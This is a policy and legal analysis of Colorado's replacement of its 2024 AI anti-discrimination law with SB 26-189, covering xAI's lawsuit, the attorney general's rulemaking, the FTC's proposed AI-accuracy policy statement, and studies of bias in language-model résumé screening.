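Senator Rodriguez, who sponsored the 2024 law, SB 24-205, also sponsored its replacement, SB 26-189. The new law regulates automated decision-making technology, which processes personal data and computes an output, such as a score or a ranking, that someone uses to make, guide or assist a decision about a person. It applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027, the day California's rules on automated decisions also start (Zweifel-Keegan 2026, *A view from DC*). The new law covers seven of the eight fields in SB 24-205, leaving out legal services.

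| | SB 24-205 | SB 26-189 |
|---|---|---|
| Duty of care against algorithmic discrimination | Yes | No |
| Risk programme, impact assessments and annual reviews | Yes, with some relief for small deployers | No |
| Diversity exception | Yes | No |
| Duty to report discrimination to the attorney general | Yes | No |
| When a tool counts | Its output assists a decision and could alter it | Its output is more than a minor factor and affects the outcome |
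| Notice before the decision | Notice to the consumer, describing the system | A prominent public notice is enough |
| After an unfavourable decision | The principal reasons and the tool's contribution | A plain description of the decision and the tool's role, within 30 days |
| Correction of personal data | Yes | Yes |
| Human review | If technically feasible | If commercially reasonable |

DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) highlights the removal of the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Legislators also removed the diversity exception. The Justice Department had based count one on the duty and count two on the exception.

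Developers must still make disclosures, but fewer than before. They must tell deployers about a tool's intended uses and known harmful uses, the categories of data they trained it on, its known limitations, and how to use and monitor it. They no longer have to predict "reasonably foreseeable" discrimination, the disclosure most open to xAI's free-speech challenge. These duties apply only if the developer marketed, configured, licensed or otherwise supplied the tool for consequential decisions.

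The Colorado General Assembly relied on existing law to address discrimination. Developers and deployers "may be held liable" under the state's anti-discrimination statutes when a covered tool materially influences a decision, and a court must divide the fault between them. A developer is liable only if the deployer used the tool in a way the developer intended, documented, marketed or contracted for. Contract terms that make one company pay for the other's discrimination are generally void, and an employer cannot defend itself by arguing that the software made the decision.

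These clauses could matter a lot, because a large software firm might otherwise use its contracts to push all the risk onto its customers. But the act creates no new private right to sue, so it is unclear whether a rejected applicant could sue a software firm that the older statutes did not already cover.

Under the revised law, the accounting applicant's prospective employer in Pueblo could meet its duty to warn her by posting a notice on its careers page. If it rejected her, it would have 30 days to describe the decision and the tool's role in it. She could then ask for the tool's name, version and developer, and for the types and sources of the data it used. She could correct the false record of a two-year employment gap, but not her score, because the right of correction excludes scores, predictions and opinions.

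She could also ask for human review, but the employer could refuse if a review was not commercially reasonable. The reviewer would need training, access to the underlying evidence and the authority to reverse the decision, and could not default to the tool's output. She would lose the right to be told the principal reasons, and the act would not have required anyone to check the tool for age bias beforehand. The signed act contains no exemption for organisations with 40 or fewer employees, although LawFuel, a legal news site, reports one.

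xAI's own position changes too. A chatbot falls outside the act if nobody markets, configures or intends it for consequential decisions and its acceptable-use policy forbids that use. xAI's consumer terms already come close to this, but its business terms do not. The company could therefore take much of Grok outside the law by rewriting a contract and giving up some customers, which is much easier than retraining a model. The act also exempts tools that someone uses solely to summarise or organise information for human review. A recruiter could probably have Grok summarise résumés without triggering any duties, but not rank them.

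One new clause could help xAI. It largely exempts health-care providers covered by the federal health privacy law, but only if they operate from a location in Colorado. A clinic in another state that treats a Coloradan may not qualify. Courts are especially suspicious of state laws that treat outside businesses worse than local ones, so the clause is arguably a better basis for a Commerce Clause claim than anything in xAI's original complaint.

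Violations still fall under the state's consumer protection law, with the same penalties. Before suing, the attorney general must send a notice and allow 60 days for a fix, if one seems possible. Companies that knowingly or repeatedly break the law lose that grace period, and the notice and grace period requirements expire in 2030. For the first year, legislators gave the Department of Law $46,190 and assumed it would need 0.4 of a full-time employee. Even without Chung's order, enforcement on that budget would probably be rare.

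### Whether the lawsuit caused the repeal

According to Bright Defense's *Colorado Rewrites Major AI Law Ahead of January 2027 Rollout*, legislators introduced SB 26-189 on 1 May 2026, four days after Chung's order, and the bill passed the Senate on 7 May and the House on 9 May. The Senate accepted the House's amendments on 12 May, and Polis signed the bill on 14 May. From these dates alone, one could conclude that the legislature gave in to a billionaire's lawsuit within five weeks of its filing.

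The earlier record makes that unlikely. In May 2024, Polis asked legislators to re-examine liability without intent before the law took effect, and he, Weiser and Rodriguez promised a revision the next month. A bill to amend the law failed in May 2025. Polis and Weiser then signed a joint letter asking for a delay until January 2027, the start date SB 26-189 eventually set. Legislators agreed only to the shorter delay that August.

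These officials' concerns were about policy rather than the Constitution, and included the risk of driving technology firms out of the state. However, Polis's objection to liability without intent overlaps with the federal case.

A working group had already drafted a replacement when xAI sued. Polis had convened the group in autumn 2025, and the bill that passed reflects its recommendations, according to McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor's enforcement blocked* (2026). The group's March draft, the Colorado AI Policy Work Group's *Concerning the Use of Automated Decision Making Technology in Consequential Decisions* (2026), already proposed repealing and re-enacting the whole part of the state's statutes that contained SB 24-205, and used the term "automated decision making technology". The draft is labelled version "Kilo", the eleventh letter of the radio alphabet, so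 quite a few versions probably preceded it. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* (2026) describes the final act as the result of several years of negotiations between supporters of consumer protection and people worried about costs.

The parties' request to the court fits this account, since they were planning the pause around a repeal effort already under way. Proskauer's *Major Developments Put Colorado's AI Law on Ice Ahead of Implementation* quotes their explanation that Weiser would not write any rules until the legislative session ended, because of the efforts to amend the law.

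The approaching start date also explains why legislators moved quickly. SB 24-205 was due to take effect on 30 June, and those who wanted to replace it had to vote before the session ended in mid-May or return for another special session. Morrison Foerster calls the result a "last-minute overhaul", which is true of the votes but not of the negotiations.

The best evidence that the lawsuit influenced the rewrite is that earlier attempts to rewrite the law had failed, and this one succeeded 20 days after the Justice Department joined the case. A legislator with doubts about the compromise might still have preferred it to defending the 2024 law against the federal government. The lawsuit may also have weakened the consumer groups' bargaining position in the final weeks.

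This seems unlikely to have decided the outcome, though. Compliance Hub, a website for compliance staff, reports that SB 26-189 passed 34 to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House. Colorado bills need 18 votes in the Senate and 33 in the House, so it could have lost 16 senators and 24 representatives and still passed. Such margins usually mean that the main interests have already reached a deal, and the March draft suggests that they had negotiated much of it before xAI sued. The act contains no findings about the lawsuit.

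The lawsuit therefore very probably did not cause the repeal, though it may have made it easier for a few legislators to vote for it. The influence of Order 14365 is harder to rule out. Trump signed the order, which threatened states with the loss of federal money, in December 2025, after Polis had convened the group but before the March draft. But Polis and Weiser had been asking for changes for eighteen months by then. The lawsuit did produce the bar on enforcement, which legislators had not put in either law.

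### The rules for the new law

SB 26-189 required the attorney general to adopt rules by 1 January 2027 on what companies must disclose after an unfavourable decision and on the rights to correction and human review. It also let the attorney general adopt rules on the meaning of "materially influence". The optional rules are the most important, because the law covers only tools that materially influence a decision. ZwillGen, a law firm, notes that the act has no blanket exemption for decisions that a human reviews.

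Weiser's office took informal comments until 13 July and published a draft on 11 August, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. The draft offered two versions of the test. Both presumed material influence in certain circumstances and let a company rebut the presumption, according to the privacy law blog Byte Back (2026). The second made it easier for companies to show that a person had made an independent judgment.

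Weiser chose the second version in a revised draft on 6 October. Under that draft, an output was presumed to have materially influenced a decision if it concerned the person, the decision-maker had reviewed it, and it was "consistent with the outcome". The business lobby objected to this presumption in particular. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) argued on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that the test confuses correlation with causation. A recruiter who studies a résumé carefully and happens to agree with the software would trigger the presumption.

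The Chamber is right that agreement does not prove influence, but a presumption only determines who has to produce the evidence. The employer knows what its recruiter read and how long the recruiter spent on it, which a rejected applicant has no way of finding out. Honest employers would mainly have to keep records, though that could still be considerable work for a company that handles thousands of applications.

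The Chamber had several further objections:

- Deployers would have to name the sources of personal data, including particular data brokers, when the Chamber thinks categories should be enough.
- They would have to give people their final scores on request, which the Chamber fears could help fraudsters work out how a model operates.
- If someone else held the data, they would have only fifteen days to list every such company.

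The objection about names is not a very convincing reading of the act, which lists "sources" separately from "types" and "categories". The fifteen-day limit looks much harder to defend, because a deployer may have to trace data through several suppliers, and the draft allowed 45 days for other requests.

Timing was the most common complaint. AFSA (2026), the trade association for consumer lenders, wrote in September that its members needed considerably more time because the rules would not be final until the last quarter of the year. It also argued that parts of the draft exceeded Weiser's authority. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reported that technology and banking groups pressed him on the schedule again at the public hearing on 26 October. The Chamber wanted at least twelve months after publication.

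Weiser stated that he would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapted. The Chamber correctly replied that such a statement is not binding, but its objection is weaker than it seems because Chung's order already gives companies a binding grace period.

Consumer groups thought the draft was too weak. In July, EPIC (2026) had joined the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, in asking for rules that would close loopholes in the act. EPIC called the October draft a positive step, but its lawyer Kara Williams testified at the hearing that many of the rules would let deployers "continue to avoid responsibility". Weiser chose the test that is easier for companies, which partly supports her criticism.

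He adopted the final rules on 19 November. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a newsletter article for recruiters, quotes the main test. The rules presume material influence if a tool produces a rank, score, classification or recommendation about a person and the employer reviews it before or during the decision. Staney mentions no requirement that the outcome match the score. If that October condition is gone, the presumption is now wider, and the Chamber's attack on the condition left its members worse off. An employer can rebut the presumption with evidence of what else the recruiter considered, how much time they had, and whether they had the authority to disagree.

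This rule may have a legal weakness, because legislators seem to have made a drafting mistake. They brought some of the rulemaking powers into force as soon as Polis signed the act, but they listed the subsection on adding parties to lawsuits where one would expect the previous one, on "materially influence". Read literally, the act gave Weiser no power to define that term until 1 January 2027, six weeks after he did so. A judge might well overlook such an obvious slip, especially if the rules and the power take effect on the same day, but a company could use it to challenge the presumption.

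### The calendar from December 2026

The adoption of the rules started the 28-day period in Chung's order for xAI to file its motion. If the period began on 19 November, the motion is due on 17 December 2026. The Clearinghouse last updated its copy of the docket three days before the adoption, so it cannot show whether xAI has filed since. The order sets no date for the court's ruling. The calendar below assumes a ruling on 1 June 2027.

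| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 November 2026 | Weiser adopts the rules |
| 17 December 2026 | xAI's motion is due |
| 1 January 2027 | SB 26-189 takes effect |
| 12 January 2027 | A new attorney general takes office |
| 1 June 2027 (assumed) | The court rules on the motion |
| 15 June 2027 | Last day on which violations are safe from enforcement |
| Mid-August 2027 | Earliest lawsuit over a fixable violation on 16 June |

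On these assumptions, the attorney general could never punish violations committed in the first 166 days after the law takes effect. Each month the court takes to rule would add about a month to that period, whoever wins. Once xAI has filed its motion, it therefore has little reason to seek a quick ruling, though Colorado has a strong one. If xAI never files, the bar has no set end date, but the attorney general could ask the court to lift it because xAI had broken the agreement.

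In *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), Davis Wright Tremaine expected SB 26-189 to take effect on 1 January unless xAI's lawsuit delayed it. The order technically delays only enforcement. Careful companies will probably comply anyway, because the act also affects their liability under older discrimination laws, which the order does not cover.

Before the court can rule, xAI will have to rewrite much of its complaint. Its claims about compelled disclosure and interstate commerce fit the new act best, because the act still requires disclosures and reaches some decisions outside the state. The Justice Department has a bigger problem, because both of its counts challenge provisions that will no longer exist on 1 January, and courts generally dismiss challenges to repealed laws as moot. To stay in the case, the department would have to argue that the new act's references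 to existing discrimination law also pressure companies to balance their results by race. That would bring its case even closer to a direct attack on disparate-impact law.

The order might also cover more than anyone intended. In May 2026, legislators passed a separate chatbot law with duties on age estimation, self-harm and the protection of teenagers. The attorney general's rulemaking page appears to describe it as an amendment to the same part of the state's statutes. xAI has an obvious interest in whether the order covers this law, because Grok is a chatbot. It could argue that the law also amends SB 24-205 and therefore falls under the bar on enforcement. A judge would probably reject this argument because the parties were dealing with a lawsuit about discrimination.

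Weiser cannot serve a third consecutive term, so his successor will take over the case eleven days after SB 26-189 starts. Under the federal rules, the new attorney general automatically replaces Weiser as the defendant, and the order continues to apply. But the successor can drop Weiser's promise to concentrate on egregious violations, propose different rules after public notice and a hearing, or ask the court to shorten the period without enforcement. The successor will also decide how hard to defend the new act, and could settle with xAI on terms that weaken it.

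## The FTC's theory and tests of whether preventing bias distorts AI output

The federal case against Colorado depends on the factual premise that a company makes its AI less accurate when it tries to prevent discrimination. The Justice Department alleges this in count one of its complaint, and Trump wrote in Order 14365 that Colorado's law might force models to produce false results. The Federal Trade Commission has gone furthest in turning the premise into a legal theory. On 1 July 2026, its two commissioners voted unanimously to seek comment on a policy statement that Order 14365 had required. The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) uses Colorado's law as its main example. The FTC's theory could apply to SB 26-189 even though legislators removed both provisions that the Justice Department attacked.

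### From users' expectations to preemption

Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that affects the consumer's choices. Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) gives the fullest account of how the FTC gets from there to Colorado:

1. AI companies have told users, explicitly or implicitly, that their systems try to achieve the user's objectives faithfully and accurately.
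2. Users reasonably expect this, within the limits of the technology.
3. A company that secretly steers its system towards some other objective is likely to deceive them, even if it does so to comply with a state law.
4. A state law that requires such deception conflicts with section 5, and federal law preempts it to that extent.

The FTC's example is a company that trains a model to distort its answer to a factual question in order to correct "historical injustices". Errors caused by technical limits do not count, and Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* adds that blocking illegal content or preventing cyberattacks doesn't either. The FTC therefore objects to hidden aims more than to wrong answers. A more accurate résumé tool could be deceptive if its developer hid such an aim, even though one that is often wrong because its developer did poor work could be lawful.

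A company can avoid the problem by disclosing what its model aims for. The disclosure has to be prominent and persistent enough to change what users expect, so a line in the terms of service may not be enough. Kevin Moriarty, a lawyer who advised a former FTC chair, writes in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (2026) that under this theory a company may give its chatbot a liberal agenda as long as it does not represent otherwise.

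Disclosure also weakens the fourth step. Federal law displaces a conflicting state law when a company cannot obey both, but a developer could obey both by adjusting its model for Colorado and telling its customers. SB 24-205 required developers to publish how they managed the risk of discrimination, so much of that adjustment would have been public anyway.

That leaves obstacle preemption, a looser kind of conflict in which a state law hinders Congress's purposes. The FTC cites *Schneidewind v. ANR Pipeline* (1988), in which the Supreme Court struck down a Michigan law on the financing of gas pipelines. But Congress had given a federal agency detailed control over that industry, whereas section 5 is a general ban on unfair and deceptive conduct. Moriarty notes that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, called obstacle preemption "an incoherent doctrine" when he was Virginia's solicitor general.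 Arnold & Porter suggest the FTC might respond that a law like Colorado's makes hidden distortion more likely, because it pushes developers into changes that are hard to disclose fully.

### The clause in SB 26-189 that worries the FTC

Compliance Alliance's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) reproduces the FTC's summary, which refers to Colorado's "recently revised" act, so the FTC knew that the old law was being replaced. The FTC objects that the new law can make AI companies liable "for discriminatory outcomes caused by their customers' use of their products", as quoted in Reed Smith's *FTC Proposes Policy Prohibiting Deceptive Steering of AI Products and Services*.

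Most of SB 26-189 cannot be read to require steering a model's outputs. Developers must document their tools, and employers must give notice and describe the tool's role in a rejection. The right to correct personal data should make outputs more accurate. Human review can change a decision without changing the model.

The only clause that might plausibly lead developers to change their models is the one on their liability under Colorado's older anti-discrimination statutes. Developers mostly cannot shift that liability to customers by contract, so they have some reason to test their models for bias and adjust them.

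That is an incentive, but the FTC's sentence on preemption is about laws that *require* deception. The clause sets no new standard of discrimination, so any pressure it creates comes from civil rights law that predates résumé software. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law and eight other organisations (2026) warned that, under the FTC's reasoning, a company could face federal liability for complying with long-standing civil rights laws as well as new AI laws.

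If the firm whose tool ranked the accountant in Pueblo found that the tool marked down applicants over fifty, and fixed it without telling anyone, the fix would not seem to deceive anyone. The employer wanted good accountants and a product it could lawfully use. A comment by the Massachusetts Attorney General (2026), which Weiser and about twenty other attorneys general joined, makes this point about expectations. It cites iTutorGroup, which paid $365,000 in 2023 to settle a federal suit over software that automatically rejected older applicants.

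The FTC has a point if the firm deletes a criterion that predicts performance well, solely to narrow a gap between groups, and still advertises its ranking as the most accurate on the market. But the problem is the false advertisement, which the FTC could sue over without displacing any state law.

### The comments

Almost every substantial comment was critical, including several from groups that dislike state AI laws. The digital rights groups Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) argue in a joint comment, *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026), that the proposal violates the First Amendment because it would let a federal agency judge which outputs are accurate enough. They compare it to requiring a newspaper editor with an undisclosed political aim to change the coverage or print a disclaimer that satisfies the government.

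They support this argument with *Moody v. NetChoice*, the precedent on which xAI bases its own free-speech claim. This puts the administration in an awkward position, because it has joined a company that says model design is protected expression while the FTC proposes to police that design. The FTC can answer that it targets misleading commercial statements, which the First Amendment does not protect. That answer works for specific advertising claims, but less well if the FTC can infer a promise of neutrality merely because a company sells a chatbot.

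The FTC offered little evidence for this inference. EFF and its partners point out that it cited no survey of what users expect, and that the companies whose slogans appear in its footnotes promise different things. xAI advertises Grok as "truth-seeking", while Anthropic advertises Claude as safe, accurate and secure. In a comment published by the think tank TechFreedom, Sayyed (2026) supports several parts of the proposal but regards such slogans as puffery, or exaggeration that ordinary buyers do not take literally. The Lawyers' Committee adds that the FTC could not name a single consumer deceived by a company's compliance with a state AI law or a civil rights law.

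EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) describes the proposal as an attempt to bypass Congress, which had refused to block state AI laws, by scaring companies out of obeying them. EPIC also thinks that companies that break those laws are more likely to be deceiving consumers than companies that follow them. That is plausible for notice rules, but EPIC gives little support for the claim.

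Some of the criticism came from the right and from free-market groups. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) wants uniform federal AI policy and agrees that state laws can harm innovation, but it knew of no state AI law that makes it impossible to comply with the FTC Act too. ICLE also argues that the large developers never promised perfect accuracy. It quotes their terms of service, in which OpenAI warns that outputs may be wrong and xAI tells Grok users not to rely on outputs as truth. This last argument is weaker than it looks, because few people read the terms and a warning about mistakes doesn't disclose a deliberate slant.

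In *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"* (2026), the R Street Institute shares the FTC's worry about a patchwork of state rules but rejects what it calls "algorithmic speech-policing". The Cato Institute thinks the FTC was right to highlight free-speech problems in state laws and urges the agency to show restraint about its own authority.

The most supportive of these comments came from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a national security think tank. FDD's *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026) calls the proposal "an important step". FDD wants companies to disclose when answers rely heavily on Chinese, Russian or Iranian state media, but its comment does not discuss Colorado or defend the theory of preemption.

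### What a policy statement can do

A policy statement announces how an agency reads the law and plans to enforce it, but it creates no duties. BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* says such statements are normally the least binding form of agency guidance and finds it curious that the FTC asked for comments on one. In *Comcast v. FCC* (2010), after the Federal Communications Commission had tried to enforce its own statement on internet freedom, a federal appeals court wrote that policy statements "are not delegations of regulatory authority".

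The FTC has a stronger tool, a formal regulation with specific prohibitions. Zweifel-Keegan describes its Credit Practices Rule of the 1980s, which banned some aggressive debt-collection tactics that certain states allowed. Creditors sued, and an appeals court upheld the rule because the FTC had limited preemption to direct conflicts. Trump did not ask for a formal regulation in Order 14365.

A judge would therefore decide independently whether section 5 displaces any part of SB 26-189. Tech Policy Press' *The FTC's AI Preemption Authority Is Limited* predicts that courts will find it does not, because they presume that Congress did not intend to override state law unless it clearly said so. xAI could still add a preemption claim when it rewrites its complaint and cite the FTC in support.

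The proposal is not final. The Federal Register's record listed no effective date at the end of August, and Broadband Breakfast's review three months later still described it as a proposal. It may affect companies anyway, because an FTC investigation is expensive and a cautious developer might stop testing its model for bias if evidence of a correction could later look like evidence of steering.

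### Experiments with identical résumés

Under the FTC's theory, a model's unadjusted output is the accurate one. Researchers can test part of this theory by giving a model two copies of a résumé that differ only in the applicant's name. If the scores differ, the name has changed the result, even though it gives an employer no lawful basis for judging how well the applicant would do the job.

Wilson and Caliskan (2024) ran an early large test of this kind in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*. They took more than 500 résumés and 500 job descriptions in nine occupations, added names associated with Black and white men and women to the résumés, and used three models to measure how closely each résumé matched each job. The models significantly favoured white-associated names in 85.1% of the tests and female-associated names in 11.1%, and Black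 men did worst. These were embedding models, which convert text into numbers for searching and do not write answers as a chatbot does.

Later studies of chatbots found different results. *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (An, Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) had five models score about 361,000 fictitious résumés with randomly assigned identities. Women scored higher than equally qualified men, but Black men scored lower. The paper estimated that, at a given cut-off, these differences would change a candidate's chance of being hired by about one to three percentage points.

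In *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions* (2025), David Rozado asked 22 models to choose between a man and a woman for jobs in 70 professions, and swapped the names so that each résumé appeared under both. The models picked the woman about 57% of the time. They also picked the candidate listed first in the prompt more than 60% of the time. Listing order has no bearing on a candidate's qualifications, so a developer who removed that preference would make the model more accurate.

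*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) comes closest to addressing the question in the Colorado case. Karvonen and Marks tested commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and several open models, but not Grok. An instruction not to discriminate seemed to work when the prompt was simple. But gaps in interview rates of up to 12 percentage points appeared when they added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. In every model, any bias favoured Black over white candidates and women over men.

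The studies' results on race conflict, and the direction of the bias seems to depend on the type of model and the prompt. All of the studies tested models that developers have since replaced, so it is risky to assume either direction for a tool on sale in December 2026. The safest conclusion is that an employer can't know which group its software disfavours without checking.

This finding helps both sides. The Justice Department's example of a tool that disadvantages white applicants is realistic. But SB 24-205 protected those applicants too, and it encouraged the kind of testing that Karvonen and Marks used to find the bias.

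The researchers also tried to remove the bias. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers, and they used a simple artificial dataset to find the directions in those lists that track race and gender. While the model read a résumé, they set the values along those directions to a neutral midpoint and left the rest unchanged. The gaps usually fell below 1% and always below 2.5%, and the models largely kept their performance on a general-knowledge test.

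Editing the models this way is literally steering them, and it brought them closer to judging the résumé, which is presumably what an employer wants. This is good evidence against the claim that preventing discrimination always distorts output. It is weaker evidence about hiring, because a general-knowledge test can't show whether the edited models chose better accountants. None of these experiments followed real applicants into a job.

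Two findings bear on the rights that SB 26-189 kept. Karvonen and Marks could not see the bias in the models' written reasoning, so an applicant who reads a description of the tool's role may learn nothing about the bias. Human review may also catch less bias than legislators hope. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim, Gueorguieva and Caliskan (2025) had 528 people screen candidates using simulated AI recommendations. Participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates when they had no biased advice, but followed biased recommendations up to 90% of the time.

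### Equal accuracy, different selection ratios

Experiments that swap names test for unequal treatment of the same résumé. The harder dispute is about disparate impact, where the federal premise is, in effect, that narrowing the gap between groups reduces accuracy.

It need not. Take 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B, and suppose that 50 in each group would do the job well. Two models each select 100 people:

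| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Selected from group A | 60, of whom 45 are capable | 50, of whom 40 are capable |
| Selected from group B | 40, of whom 35 are capable | 50, of whom 40 are capable |
| Selection ratio | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Capable people selected | 80 | 80 |
| Correct judgements | 160 of 200 | 160 of 200 |

Both models are right 80% of the time and give the employer 80 capable people. Model 1 rejects 15 capable people in group B and only 5 in group A. Model 2 might use a work sample where model 1 used postcodes, and neither needs group membership as an input. An employer that switches to model 2 loses nothing, but some people in group A lose out because their group gets ten fewer places. That loss is the part of the Justice Department's argument about fixed places that still holds.

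According to *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke, Kim and colleagues, 2024), such pairs of models are common. Developers make many arbitrary choices when they build a model, and different choices often lead to similar accuracy but different gaps between groups. The paper argues that companies should therefore have to search for the less discriminatory version. Federal employment law already lends some support to this duty through its test of equally effective alternatives.

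*Fundamental Limits in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) examines how far a search for a less discriminatory model can get. Someone looking back at a fixed set of applicants can almost always find a model with a smaller gap between groups, but that model may do no better on the next set. Finding the best model is also computationally intractable in the worst case, and a model that merely satisfies the employer can leave everyone worse off, including the group it was meant to help. The paper nonetheless finds that search methods that take little compute work remarkably well. This suggests that searching for a better model is a reasonable precaution for a Colorado developer, but that a plaintiff who finds one afterwards has only weak evidence against the developer.

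### When closing the gap costs accuracy

Suppose instead that 60 people in group A and 40 in group B would do the job well, perhaps because group B had less access to training. A model that makes no mistakes selects exactly those 100 people, and its selection ratio is 0.67.

To accept 55 people from group A and 45 from group B, which just meets the four-fifths guideline, the employer has to reject five capable people from group A and accept five from group B who will struggle. Those ten mistakes in 200 judgements reduce accuracy to 95%. Accepting equal numbers from each group would mean 20 mistakes and 90% accuracy.

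A short formula covers both cases. In each group, the share of people a model misjudges must be at least the difference between the share it selects and the share who are capable. With two groups of equal size, this gives

minimum error rate = (gap in capability − gap in selection) ÷ 2.

The result is (0.20 − 0.10) ÷ 2 = 0.05 for 55 against 45, and (0.20 − 0) ÷ 2 = 0.10 for equal selection.

The trade-off is real, and the Massachusetts Attorney General overstates the case in writing that none of the adjustments companies make to comply with the law reduces accuracy. But a tool that is right 80% of the time already has an error rate of 20%, twice the minimum that equal selection requires here. The formula therefore allows a model that selects the groups at equal rates with no loss of accuracy, although the developer may lack the data to build it.

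The loss also tends to be small near the cut-off, where a tool can barely tell applicants apart. If the last five people selected from group A each have a 52% chance of doing well, and the next five from group B each have 48%, replacing the first five with the second costs

5 × (0.52 − 0.48) = 0.2

of a capable employee on average. An employer that did this by looking at race would still break federal law, however little it cost.

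### What would make a prediction true

No experiment can determine which of these models is truthful. EFF and its partners observe that accuracy is easy to define for a system that diagnoses disease from labelled cases, and harder for one that evaluates job applicants. A score that gives applicants a 70% chance of success is wrong only if, among many applicants with that score, far more or fewer than 70% succeed, so one applicant's failure does not make it false.

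Even then, someone has to decide what counts as success. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Obermeyer, Powers, Vogeli and colleagues, 2019) examined software that American hospitals used to pick patients for extra care. The software predicted patients' costs about equally well for Black and white patients. But hospitals and insurers spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the software ranked Black patients as healthier than they were. Correcting the disparity would have raised the Black share of patients selected for help from 17.7% to 46.5%. A company that switched the software's target from cost to illness would have changed the racial makeup of the patients selected and measured need more accurately. Hiring tools have a similar weakness if they learn from managers' ratings, and employers never find out how the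 people they rejected would have performed.

There is also a mathematical obstacle. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that when groups succeed at different rates, an imperfect score cannot meet two conditions at once. The first is that a given score corresponds to the same chance of success in every group. The second is that successful people receive the same average score in every group, and so do unsuccessful people. A developer has to give up one kind of fairness, and "accuracy" does not determine which.

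The experiments can't answer the constitutional question either. Karvonen and Marks had to use race to find the part of the model that responded to race. A developer that uses their method would also take race into account to build a tool that largely ignores it. Under the Justice Department's argument as written, both the use of race in development and the resulting tool are suspect. No court has yet decided whether they are suspect under equal protection law.

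## The charge that the government sided with a billionaire against consumer protection

Even if the equal protection argument is sound, the Justice Department may have had other reasons for making it. Some critics believe that the administration does legal favours for Musk because he is rich and close to Trump, and that this harms ordinary people. Their accusation combines three claims, any of which could be true without the others: that Musk received a favour, that consumers lost protection, and that the department's Civil Rights Division reversed its purpose.

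### What the critics say

The bluntest accusations of favouritism concern a different xAI case. In April 2026 the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued xAI in Mississippi over gas turbines that power one of its data centres. On 15 June the Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the suit. Four days later Talking Points Memo published *The Trump DOJ Is Trying to Do Elon Musk a Big Favor*, by the legal commentator Madiba Dennie. *In boost to Musk, Justice Department seeks to dismiss air pollution lawsuit* (Daly and Condon, 2026) quotes Laura Thoms of Earthjustice, an environmental law firm that represents the NAACP, calling the motion a "desperate attempt to protect wealthy tech companies".

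Critics usually make a broader complaint about consumer protection. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* describes the Colorado dispute as an early proxy battle over who will control the American AI economy. It cites critics who fear that federal policy puts "rapid commercialization" ahead of accountability and consumer protection. EPIC had made a similar criticism of the White House's legislative framework in March.

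Civil rights groups have made the claim of a reversal in different ways. A year before the Colorado case, the Leadership Conference objected to the administration's retreat from disparate impact. Abre' Conner, the NAACP's director of environmental and climate justice, responded to the Mississippi motion by accusing the government of "federal bullying and authoritarianism".

Colorado officials were more reserved. On the day the department intervened, a spokesman for Weiser said the office would "do our talking in our court papers", according to the Miami Herald's *Justice Department joins Elon Musk company's lawsuit against Colorado AI regulations* (2026).

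### Musk's ties to Trump

Daly and Condon note that Musk gave more money to Trump's 2024 presidential campaign than any other donor. On 19 November 2024, two weeks after the election, the two men watched a test flight by Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, together in Texas. In early 2025 Musk led the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting project. Trump gave Musk a golden key in the Oval Office on 30 May 2025, and Fox News ran a picture of the occasion in its report on the Colorado case.

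Within a week Trump and Musk were quarrelling in public over Trump's budget bill, and Trump suggested cancelling Musk's government contracts. They later made peace. By June 2026 Musk was spending heavily on the midterm elections, and SpaceX, which by then owned xAI, had billions of dollars in federal contracts. SpaceX went public on 12 June, three days before the Justice Department filed its motion in Mississippi.

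Musk also worked with David Sacks at the payments company PayPal around 2000. Sacks, who later wrote much of the administration's AI policy, was Trump's special adviser for AI when Trump signed Order 14365.

These facts show that Musk had access and that the president had reasons to please him, but not that anyone asked for help in Colorado. The administration's hostility to laws like Colorado's also probably did not depend on Musk's standing with Trump. Trump signed Order 14319, with its argument that DEI makes AI untruthful, on 23 July 2025, while he and Musk were still estranged, and the administration applied that argument to Colorado's law five months later.

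### The administration's answer

Officials say they acted on principle and policy. Sacks wrote that developers should not have to "alter truthful output to comply with DEI", according to Axios. The department's lawyers argued in their complaint that SB 24-205 endangered America's lead in AI and would "disproportionately burden small businesses and start-ups", as The Colorado Sun (2026) reported. The point about small businesses is only partly right, because the statute exempted many small deployers from its most expensive duties.

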